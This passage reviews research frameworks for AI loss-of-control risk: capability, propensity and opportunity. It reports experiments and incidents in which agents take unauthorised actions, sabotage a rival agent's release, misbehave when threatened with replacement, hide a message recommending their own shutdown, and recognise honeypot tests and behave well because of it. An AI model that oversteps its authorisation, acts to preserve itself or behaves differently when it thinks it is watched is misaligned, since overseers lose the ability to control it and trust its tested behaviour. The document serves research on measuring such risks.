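| Scheme | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Technical ability, including the ability to act covertly | Inclination to cause harm | The chance to cause harm undetected, given access and safeguards |
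| METR | Harmful actions that agents could take | Whether they might attempt them | Whether attempts could succeed, given safeguards |
| Stix and colleagues | Behaviour under ideal conditions | Usual behaviour in deployment | Deployment context, affordances and permissions |
| Huang and colleagues | Autonomy, hacking and knowledge of weapons | Five motives, such as self-preservation | No separate factor; evasion of monitoring takes its place |

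A model that hides its actions well would score higher on capability in one scheme and higher on monitoring evasion in another. Huang and colleagues' scheme also has no factor for access, so on its own it can't distinguish a model in a sealed laboratory from the same model in a bank.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues concentrate on a system's surroundings because they think the science of capabilities and propensities is too immature to base policy on. A company can restrict an agent's access to a bank account, for example, without first resolving the scientific questions. Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities and propensities a system would need to cause a loss of control. Even when they agree on a capability, they may disagree about what it includes. Many worry about systems that replicate and adapt without human help, but they dispute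 whether a system must copy itself to be dangerous. They also don't know what level of each ability is dangerous, or how several moderate abilities combine.

The Playbook divides a system's surroundings into three parts, which fit the wholesaler's invoice agent as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The intended use and the setting | Paying suppliers for a wholesaler |
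| Affordances | The resources and means of acting available to the system | The connection to the bank and the money in the account |
| Permissions | What the system may do with its affordances | Paying up to $10,000 without approval |

Raising this agent's bank balance from $20,000 to $20 million did not change its score on any of the three autonomy scales applied earlier, but here it counts as a larger affordance.

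Systems used in the same setting can carry different stakes. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transcribes archived documents for an army with one that helps it choose targets. What an agent can do also depends on its affordances and permissions together. An agent with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them, and permission to publish would be useless without access to the site.

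Stix and colleagues advise companies to give an AI system only what its task needs, to check whether one failure could spread to connected systems, and to rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. Limits like these can reduce the size of a harm as well as its probability. For example, the invoice agent can't lose more than $20,000 if that is all it can access.

The approach still depends partly on uncertain judgments about capability. To decide whether an agent can safely run its own code, a company has to judge what the agent could do with that freedom, which differs greatly between weak and strong models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly criticizes work on outside factors for giving little systematic assessment of the underlying capabilities and propensities.

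Stix and colleagues expect access restrictions to weaken over time. Restrictions make systems less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to loosen them, and more advanced systems may persuade people to grant more access or find ways to get it themselves. Delaney and colleagues similarly expect arguments based on motive to matter most in the long run, when capable systems with broad access could do harm if they were inclined to. Restricting access is a good policy for now and gives researchers time to study propensity, but it can't replace that research.

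### Why the factors might multiply

If harm requires ability, inclination and a chance, then removing any one of them prevents it. Multiplication has this property, because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is. For harm that a system causes deliberately, the laws of probability give

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{chance})\times P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{chance})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt}),$$

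where the bar means "given" and an attempt requires a chance. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices, and 500 of them offer a chance to divert money. If it tries 1% of the time and half its attempts succeed, we should expect 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5 thefts. Halving any of the three factors would halve the thefts.

This equation holds even if the factors influence one another, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Measuring the factors separately and multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose an alarm would stop any theft in 250 of the 500 cases, and the agent can tell which ones. It never tries when the alarm is on, and it tries 2% of the time when the alarm is off. Its average rate of attempts is still 1%, and a theft attempted at random would still succeed half the time, so multiplying the averages again gives 2.5 thefts. But the agent makes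 about five attempts, and all of them succeed.

In real systems, capability, propensity and opportunity probably affect one another. More able models may find openings that weaker ones miss. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour in agents, defines opportunity as the harmful actions available to an agent in its deployment, which depend partly on its capabilities. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords might give itself further privileges. Opportunity also affects capability, since tools bring a system closer to the limit of its ability. Propensity can affect opportunity because people are likely to give more access to systems that have behaved well.

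Capability and propensity can also change together. Huang and colleagues tested several Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, and found that reasoning raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33% and generally raised their capability scores too. A developer who turns on reasoning to get better work from a model may therefore also increase its propensity for misalignment.

Huang and colleagues nonetheless multiply their three scores, and the product predicted behaviour in simulations fairly well. Across 13 models, it correlated at 0.84 with how often a model completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing. They argue that capability alone can't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often.

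This is encouraging evidence for splitting risk into factors, but 13 models is a small sample, and a standard 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built each simulation around one item from each of their three factors, so the scores and the outcomes partly measure the same things. They acknowledge that simply multiplying the factors leaves out the finer interactions between them. Their scores aren't probabilities, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that putting unrelated measures on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable.

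### Measuring propensity with an ideal band

Capability tests can usually assume that more is better, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a model whose risk aversion lies within an ideal band chooses the 50% chance of $30.

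For capability, the standard model is the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. With ability $\theta$, difficulty $b$ and slope $a$, the probability of success on a question is

$$P=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For a propensity, $\theta$ is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, and each question has a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a curve that rises around the lower limit by one that falls around the upper limit:

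$$P=\frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2},\qquad r=\frac{u-l}{2},\qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1.$$

The denominator makes success certain at the midpoint, however narrow the band is. To see why this is desirable, suppose a model must choose the fuller of two pots and has some preference for red or blue. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can prefer red fairly strongly and still choose correctly. The first question has the narrower band, but a model that prefers blue should get both right. The adjusted slope $a'$ is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps success close to 50% at the edges.

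For a band from −2 to 4 with a slope of 1, half the width is $r=3$, so $a'=e^{1/3}\approx1.40$ and the denominator is about 0.97. For a system at position 6, the rising curve is almost exactly 1 and the falling curve is $\sigma(-2.79)\approx0.058$. The probability of success is therefore 0.058/0.97, or about 0.06. The last column of the table shows what happens without an upper limit.

| Position of the system | Success with a band from −2 to 4 | Success with a lower limit of −2 only |
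|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

As the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes a constant 1 and the two corrections disappear. This leaves the ordinary capability curve, with the lower limit as the difficulty. Capability is thus the special case in which a system can't have too much of the quality being measured.

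### What the propensity model predicts

To place a system on a scale, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give it many easy questions with different bands and find the position that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They tried this on twelve models and four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. They used instructions to push each model to seven levels, from −3 to +3. In most cases, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured position was at least 0.9.

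The scale evidently responds to changes in behaviour, but the result also means a few lines of instructions can greatly change a model's propensity. Propensity therefore depends partly on the system and not just on the weights, and a developer's measurement before release may not hold for a product that gives the model different instructions.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether propensities improve predictions that already take capability into account. They trained a program to use ADeLe's 18 demand ratings to predict which questions a model would get right, then added propensity ratings. They measured accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as in the ADeLe results for GPT-4o. AUROC is the chance that the program rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

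The main test used 360 questions, each with an accompanying text. For half of them, the text did not contain the answer, and the model was supposed to say so. Instructions made each model overcautious, neutral or overconfident. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the instructions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues chose questions on which that propensity should matter, which made an improvement more likely.

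They then repeated the comparison on six benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including questions from law school admission and civil service exams.

| Questions to predict | Average gain in AUROC | Models with a gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a benchmark left out of training | 0.019 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |
| From benchmarks included in training | 0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |

With propensities included, the program ranked about 19 more pairs per 1,000 correctly on unfamiliar benchmarks. If propensities added nothing, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000. However, the 12 models answered the same questions and several belong to the same families, so their results are not independent. On familiar benchmarks, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

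The gain is real but modest, and it concerns task success, such as answering law school admission test questions correctly, rather than harm. The added ratings also describe the questions, so they help predict which ones a given model will get wrong. They don't show that a model's own position on a propensity scale predicts whether it will cause more harm than an equally capable model.

The same mathematics could describe safe behaviour if researchers chose a different outcome to model. The ideal level of trust for an invoice agent lies in a band, because an agent that trusts everyone will pay fraudulent bills and one that trusts nobody will leave honest suppliers unpaid. Researchers would have to compare where agents fall relative to the band with records of bad payments to learn whether it predicts danger.

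*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Some, such as the need for power and Machiavellianism, look more relevant to danger than a preference for red. Each propensity has a scale from −3 to +3, and the full set contains 8,376 artificial questions. As a check, a language model judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. It matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

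That check concerns the quality of the questions, and Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system. Most of the scales also come from human psychology. Psychologists distinguish a need for power from valuing power, for example, but Romero and colleagues say researchers still have to show whether this difference exists in AI agents.

### When a model recognises the test

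*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the study of propensities as research into how often, and why, AI systems use capabilities that undermine control. Frequency is difficult to measure because a system can show a propensity only when it has an opportunity to act on it. For example, testers can't observe whether a model would steal money if it has no access to any. They therefore set up honeypots, which are situations where the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. But a capable model may recognise a honeypot and behave well for that reason.

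Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 honeypots as tests and misbehaves in none of them, but misbehaves in five of the other 100. The tester records a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, but the rate is 5% when the model believes nobody is testing it. A more capable model might recognise 990 of the honeypots and look safer, even if it behaved no better when it believed nobody was testing it.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily exploit it. Huang and colleagues found an average score of 0.71 for awareness of being monitored or tested, but only 0.18 for hiding capabilities and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined strong awareness with little tendency to act against its monitors. But these figures also come from tests, and a model that hides its behaviour well would get a low score for hiding it.

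Delaney and colleagues recommend looking for signs of deception inside the network and keeping records of misbehaviour in actual use. These records avoid the artificiality of a honeypot, but they cover only the opportunities a system has already had. If an agent has spent a year paying only small invoices, its clean record doesn't show whether it would steal $20 million given the opportunity.

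## Experiments that change opportunity while the model stays the same

Experimenters can give a model a chance to overstep in some runs and withhold it in others, rather than waiting for chances to arise in ordinary use. Because the model is the same in every run, its underlying capability can't explain any difference in behaviour.

### The Tencent experiment

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The models did routine jobs in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset, while the researchers switched three factors on and off independently.

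| Factor | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to finish | Normal conditions | A deadline, a storage limit or a performance target |
| Missing limits | The agent sees its full instructions throughout | Partway through, a summary replaces the earlier conversation and omits what the agent must not do |
| Opportunity | No tool can carry out a forbidden action | Such a tool appears after the agent has done the authorised steps |

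None of these factors changes what the agent is authorised to do, and it always has an authorised way to proceed. In one job, the agent must plan how to reverse a faulty software update without touching the live system, and if a check fails it must wait for the person in charge. One model asked that person for a decision when the summary kept these limits, but reversed the update itself when the summary left them out.

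Ying and colleagues counted only unauthorised effects, not bad intentions or blocked attempts. The main part of the study tested five models on six jobs under eight combinations of factors, repeating each setup five times, for 1,200 runs in total. The following table combines the runs with and without pressure.

| Limits | Opportunity | Runs with an unauthorised effect | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
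| Intact | No | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Intact | Yes | 28 of 300 | 9.3% | 6.5–13.2% |
| Missing | No | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Missing | Yes | 165 of 300 | 55.0% | 49.3–60.5% |

Opportunity added 9.33 percentage points when the limits were intact and 55 points when they were missing. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

$$(55.00-0)-(9.33-0)=45.67 .$$

Pressure raised the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%, but that average includes 600 runs in which no unauthorised effect was possible. When the agent had the opportunity and the limits were missing, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. Across models, that change ranged from a rise of 26.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to a fall of 6.7 points for MiniMax-M2.7. These per-model figures are rough because each model had only 30 runs at each level of pressure.

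Ying and colleagues then tried ten new jobs, all with pressure and an opportunity. Unauthorised effects occurred in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were missing, and in none of 250 runs when the limits were restored. The forbidden tool was available in both cases, so its presence alone can't explain the failures.

A final 100 runs tested whether shortening the conversation itself caused the overstepping. On four of the new jobs, agents overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them. The 87% is higher than the earlier 62% because these four jobs had the highest rates. The four parts of the study total 1,800 runs.

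### What the Tencent results establish

The 600 runs without an opportunity had no unauthorised effects partly by definition, because an agent can't cause one if no available tool can produce it. Those runs mainly confirm that the simulation worked. The 45.7-point interaction is also less impressive than it sounds, because two of the four rates are fixed at zero, which leaves only the gap between 55% and 9.3%. The main finding is that removing the limits made unauthorised effects about six times as common among agents with an opportunity.

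The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because each row contains repeated runs of only 30 model-job pairs. Across all eight combinations of factors, the rate averaged 39% for recovering a lost file but only 2% for improving an evaluation score, so a different selection of jobs could have given a figure very different from 55%.

A model can also break a rule because it doesn't know about it, which doesn't show a propensity to break rules. An assistant that emails an outside lawyer on request, for example, is doing its job if it doesn't know that its employer forbids this. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and on some more general safety rules. The models never broke a rule they could see. They took the prohibited action in 30% of runs after a summary had replaced the conversation, and in 47% when nobody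 had given them the rule.

However, how a model acts when its limits are unclear is a propensity, and the models in the Tencent study differed widely. When the ten new jobs combined pressure, an opportunity and missing limits, HY4-preview caused unauthorised effects in 30% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 92%. In one job, the agent had to recommend what to do about a group of abusive accounts. HY4-preview asked the policy lead to approve the suspensions, while DeepSeek-V4-flash suspended five accounts itself. If the simulation is a good guide to real work, a company could therefore cut the rate by two-thirds by switching from MiniMax to HY4, without restricting access to anything.

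### Opportunities that an agent has to notice

An agent may have permission to do something and still never consider it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of a model prepare separate software releases on a shared system. Each copy's permissions let it interfere with the other's release, but its assignment covered only its own. Kanchi kept these permissions the same and varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering, and whether the agent was told what interfering would achieve. The table shows how many of 52 runs involved interference.

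| Reward | Interference listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | Yes or no | 0 in each case | 0 in each case | 0 in each case |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents in the top row still had the tool they needed to interfere, so their zeros, unlike those in the Tencent study, aren't true by definition. A rating based only on permissions would be the same for every row, even though Sonnet 4.5 went from never interfering to interfering every time. Listing the action may not be necessary. In a smaller test in another setting, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs when the action wasn't listed. A model that explores its tools more thoroughly might also find the option by itself.

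The agents may have had little else to try under competition, since the one that started behind never finished its own release. But two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs, including ten runs each in a condition where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 both interfered nine times out of ten. The newer models' stated reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness. Only about 28% mentioned that the other agent's work was outside their assignment, so it is unclear whether these models would respect an assignment when overstepping it seemed harmless. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested.

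*AM-Bench* offers further evidence that opportunity alone isn't enough to cause misconduct. It tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, and separately removed the threat to the agent, such as being replaced, and the opportunity for misconduct. The table gives misconduct rates for four of the models.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
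| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever misbehaved, whatever opportunities the scenario offered. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in about a third of runs even without the planted opportunity, presumably because its ordinary tools gave it other ways to misbehave. A company that removes one obvious opportunity may therefore leave others in place. Another language model judged the misconduct, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with a human expert's on a sample of 105 responses (a kappa of 0.79).

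### Surroundings that change what a model tries

In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept an opportunity in place and changed other features of the surroundings. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

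The researchers varied 12 features independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. Examples are whether the agent's goal conflicts with the company's and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about consulting people. If $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, the statistical model is

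$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_{12},$$

where $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. Adding 0.69 to the right-hand side doubles the odds, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 2%, or one of 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from stating a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model to avoid misaligned behaviour and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Whether the misbehaviour would succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but they note that their cues about success were subtler than those about goal conflicts.

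These results show that an agent's surroundings affect what it tries as well as what it can do. A company that gives an agent a conflicting goal may make the agent riskier without giving it any new access.

The results are better evidence about which features matter than about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Early versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. Several Claude models also wrote that they suspected a test. Some of the behaviour was mild. In 59% of runs in one environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to send an email its user had requested, but it and the other Claude 4.5 models often just asked the user for clarification first.

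### The competing-hazards model

An agent that fails at a job may try again, and each attempt is another chance to do something unauthorised. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts. The run ends when the agent finishes the job, stops safely, causes an unauthorised effect or runs out of attempts. Each of the first three endings has a hazard, which is the chance that it happens at a given attempt if the run has lasted that long. "Hazard" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply danger.

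The hazard of an unauthorised effect is

$$e=a\times b,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something unauthorised and $b$ is the chance that the surroundings let it succeed. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run. Let $s$ be the hazard of finishing and $g$ the hazard of stopping safely. If the hazards stay constant, the chance of an unauthorised effect within $K$ attempts is

$$F(K)=\frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right],\qquad h=s+g+e .$$

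The bracketed term is the chance that the run has ended by then, and $e/h$ is the share of endings that are unauthorised effects. Bouke's example compares two agents that never stop safely and get ten attempts each. The last row of the table adds an agent that sometimes stops safely.

| Agent | $s$ | $e$ | $g$ | Unauthorised effect within 10 attempts | With unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
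| Slow | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 9% | 50% |
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 45% | 50% |
| Fast, sometimes stops | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 32% | 33% |

In a test with ten attempts, the slow agent looks about five times as safe as the fast one. But if a company allowed the slow agent 100 attempts, the chance of an unauthorised effect would rise to 43%. An operator who would accept at most a 5% chance could give the slow agent five attempts and the fast agent none.

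Very different agents can also have the same value of $e$. Suppose one agent tries something unauthorised in 10% of attempts and always succeeds, while another tries in 50% of attempts and a firewall stops four out of five of those tries. Both have $e=0.10$, so with $s=0.10$ and no safe stopping, each has a 45% chance of causing an unauthorised effect within ten attempts. If the firewall fails, the first agent's chance stays at 45%, but the second's rises to 83%.

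Bouke warns that $a$ and $b$ don't cleanly separate the agent from its surroundings. Blocking an agent may change what it tries next, and its choice of action affects whether it succeeds. In the Tencent study, forbidden actions always worked when the tool was available, so $b$ was 1. Bouke therefore attributes the fall from 62% to 0% to a change in $a$, even though the researchers used the same models and changed only the information they gave them.

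Published figures are easy to misread as estimates of $a$ and $b$. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older models on simulated bank transfers. On one type of task, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the software blocked them all, and completed them in 41% when the software allowed them all. Because these figures come from separate conditions, the gap more likely reflects a difference in what the agent tried. Bouke mistakenly treats them as measurements from the same runs, which would make $b$ one half.

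### The audit of 22 incidents

Bouke also examined reports of 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the agent to affect things outside its authorised scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effects inside a sandbox. Only one incident, the deletion of a company's production database, happened in ordinary deployment. The rest happened in testing or training.

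The figure of 20 out of 22 is little help in judging how much permissive surroundings raise risk. Companies usually write an incident report because something happened, and it could happen only if the surroundings allowed it. Similarly, nearly every burglary report describes a building that someone managed to enter, so we can't use those reports to work out how often locks keep burglars out. Bouke acknowledges that the incident reports don't count blocked attempts, so we can't use them to estimate $b$.

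One incident does allow a comparison between tasks. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation set up a message board without permission. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents may be more inclined to overstep when no authorised approach works. But they may also spend longer on such tasks and so have more chances to overstep, and the ratio can't separate these explanations.

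The reports also show that an agent's surroundings can prevent it from stopping. In 13 incidents, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help, but it is unclear from the reports whether it had any way to stop. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. Someone who saw only the final outcome could mistake this for persistence. A second reader of the 22 reports agreed with the first in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% on whether its task was feasible, mostly because the reports left feasibility unclear.

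Safety tests could supply the missing counts of blocked attempts, but few do. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke reviewed, only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. In most of the others, a low rate of unauthorised effects could mean either that the agent rarely attempted unauthorised actions or that its environment usually blocked them.

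## Rules for turning several scores into one judgement of danger

An aggregation rule turns several scores into one verdict, for example by adding them or by taking the lowest. Bouke's model includes a formula for combining its factors, but most frameworks that rate AI systems on several axes have no such rule. Without one, a regulator can't tell from the scores alone whether to worry more about a system that scores higher on autonomy or one that scores higher on generality.

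### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four axes

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The table gives three of these scales. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability at any task |
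| 1 | Automates one task | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different mental abilities |
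| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates its own goals | Every human cognitive task |

Efficacy is how much an agent can affect the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from the agent's impact within its environment and the type of environment. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, operators can often undo what the agent does. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly.

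| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we number the impacts 1 to 3 and the environments 0 to 2, every entry below the first row of this matrix is the sum of the two. One step up in impact therefore counts as much as one step up in environment, and a program with complete control of a simulated city gets the same score of 3 as a robot that can do a few minor things in a real hospital. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a rough guide and say its weights may need adjusting. The matrix also has no obvious column for the wholesaler's invoice agent, which moves real money without going through a person or touching a physical object.

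Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then profile four systems. The last three columns below, which are not theirs, combine the levels by adding them, multiplying them or taking the lowest.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 108 | 3 |
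| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 128 | 2 |

Waymo ranks first when the scores are added or multiplied, but Claude ranks first when each system is judged by its lowest score. Any rule that counts higher scores as more dangerous will rank three of the six pairs the same way, because Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every axis, and Waymo scores higher than AlphaGo on every axis. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher on at least one axis, so the scores alone don't show which is more dangerous.

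Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a reason to stop at profiles, since each axis calls for a different response. Autonomy determines how closely someone should monitor an agent, and efficacy determines how strong its safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is pursuing the right thing. Generality affects whether rules for a single industry are enough. A Waymo car and a Claude agent may need different safeguards. But if an agency can inspect only one of them, the profiles don't help it choose which.

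### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and proposes regulating systems according to how many of these three properties are strong.

| Risk tier | Strong axes | Required before training | Required before deployment |
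|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, a permanent off-switch and other controls |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Autonomy counts as strong if a system can carry out long or consequential tasks with little oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A further tier prohibits models that exceed a limit on computing power until countries agree to lift the limit.

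For legal liability, Aguirre uses a minimum rule instead. A developer whose system is strong on all three axes would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. If the system is weak, narrow or passive, the developer can apply for an exemption and return to ordinary liability, which in the United States generally requires fault. One low score can therefore be enough, so a system that is strong on two axes could qualify even though it needs audits under the tiers.

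In July 2026 an international group of AI safety researchers repeated the claim that systems combining autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to align or control. They illustrated it with a robotic lawn mower, which has high autonomy but little generality or intelligence, and a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be autonomous and intelligent, but they consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it can only drive.

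The general claim doesn't help us choose between adding, multiplying and taking the minimum, because any rule under which each axis increases the danger will put a system that is high on all three at the top. The judgement about the car is more informative, since a sum would give the car a fairly high score, whereas a product or a minimum would give it a low one because its generality is low.

That seems right for a lasting loss of control. A system that can only drive can't copy itself to another computer or talk an engineer out of switching it off. But the rule is a poor guide to accidents. A car can kill someone without being general, and a fault in shared software could affect a whole fleet at once. The lawn mower's lack of intelligence could even make it more dangerous, if it can't tell a child's foot from long grass.

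Counting strong axes handles misuse even less well. Suppose a program can design pathogens better than any human expert but can do nothing else, and acts only when someone runs it. It is strong only in intelligence, so it falls in tier 1 and needs no registration before training. Aguirre lists MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in at least tier 2. The game-playing program would face stricter automatic requirements than the one that designs pathogens. Regulators could still demand a safety case for the pathogen program, because tier 1 lets them consider its risk and use, but they would be relying on what they know about pathogens rather than on the count of strong axes.

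Aguirre does recognise the problem of misuse. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes systems with only one of the three properties as the least problematic, but warns that an AI tool isn't automatically safe and compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. Aguirre worries that AI could replace the team of chemists that someone would otherwise need to make a chemical weapon. To address misuse, which the three axes can't do, Aguirre proposes strict limits on which systems developers may release publicly.

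The chapter also recommends building larger systems from simpler components, none of which comes close to AGI. People can then monitor how the components work together. That may well be safer, but the combined system can rate higher than any of its parts, as with ExxonMobil's drilling-data agents. A narrow expert program, a general but mediocre planner and a simple script that runs unattended might each be in tier 1, while the system that combines them is in tier 3.

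### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith also requires three properties to occur together, but they are different ones. The systems at issue in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* have:

- **Advanced capability**: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning**: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
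- **Strategic awareness**: the model they plan with is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people.

A system with strategic awareness could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that understanding in its plans. In 2021, Carlsmith thought some self-driving cars planned but none had this awareness. The international group would say such a car is safe because it can do only a few kinds of task, while Carlsmith would say it is safe because it doesn't understand its own situation.

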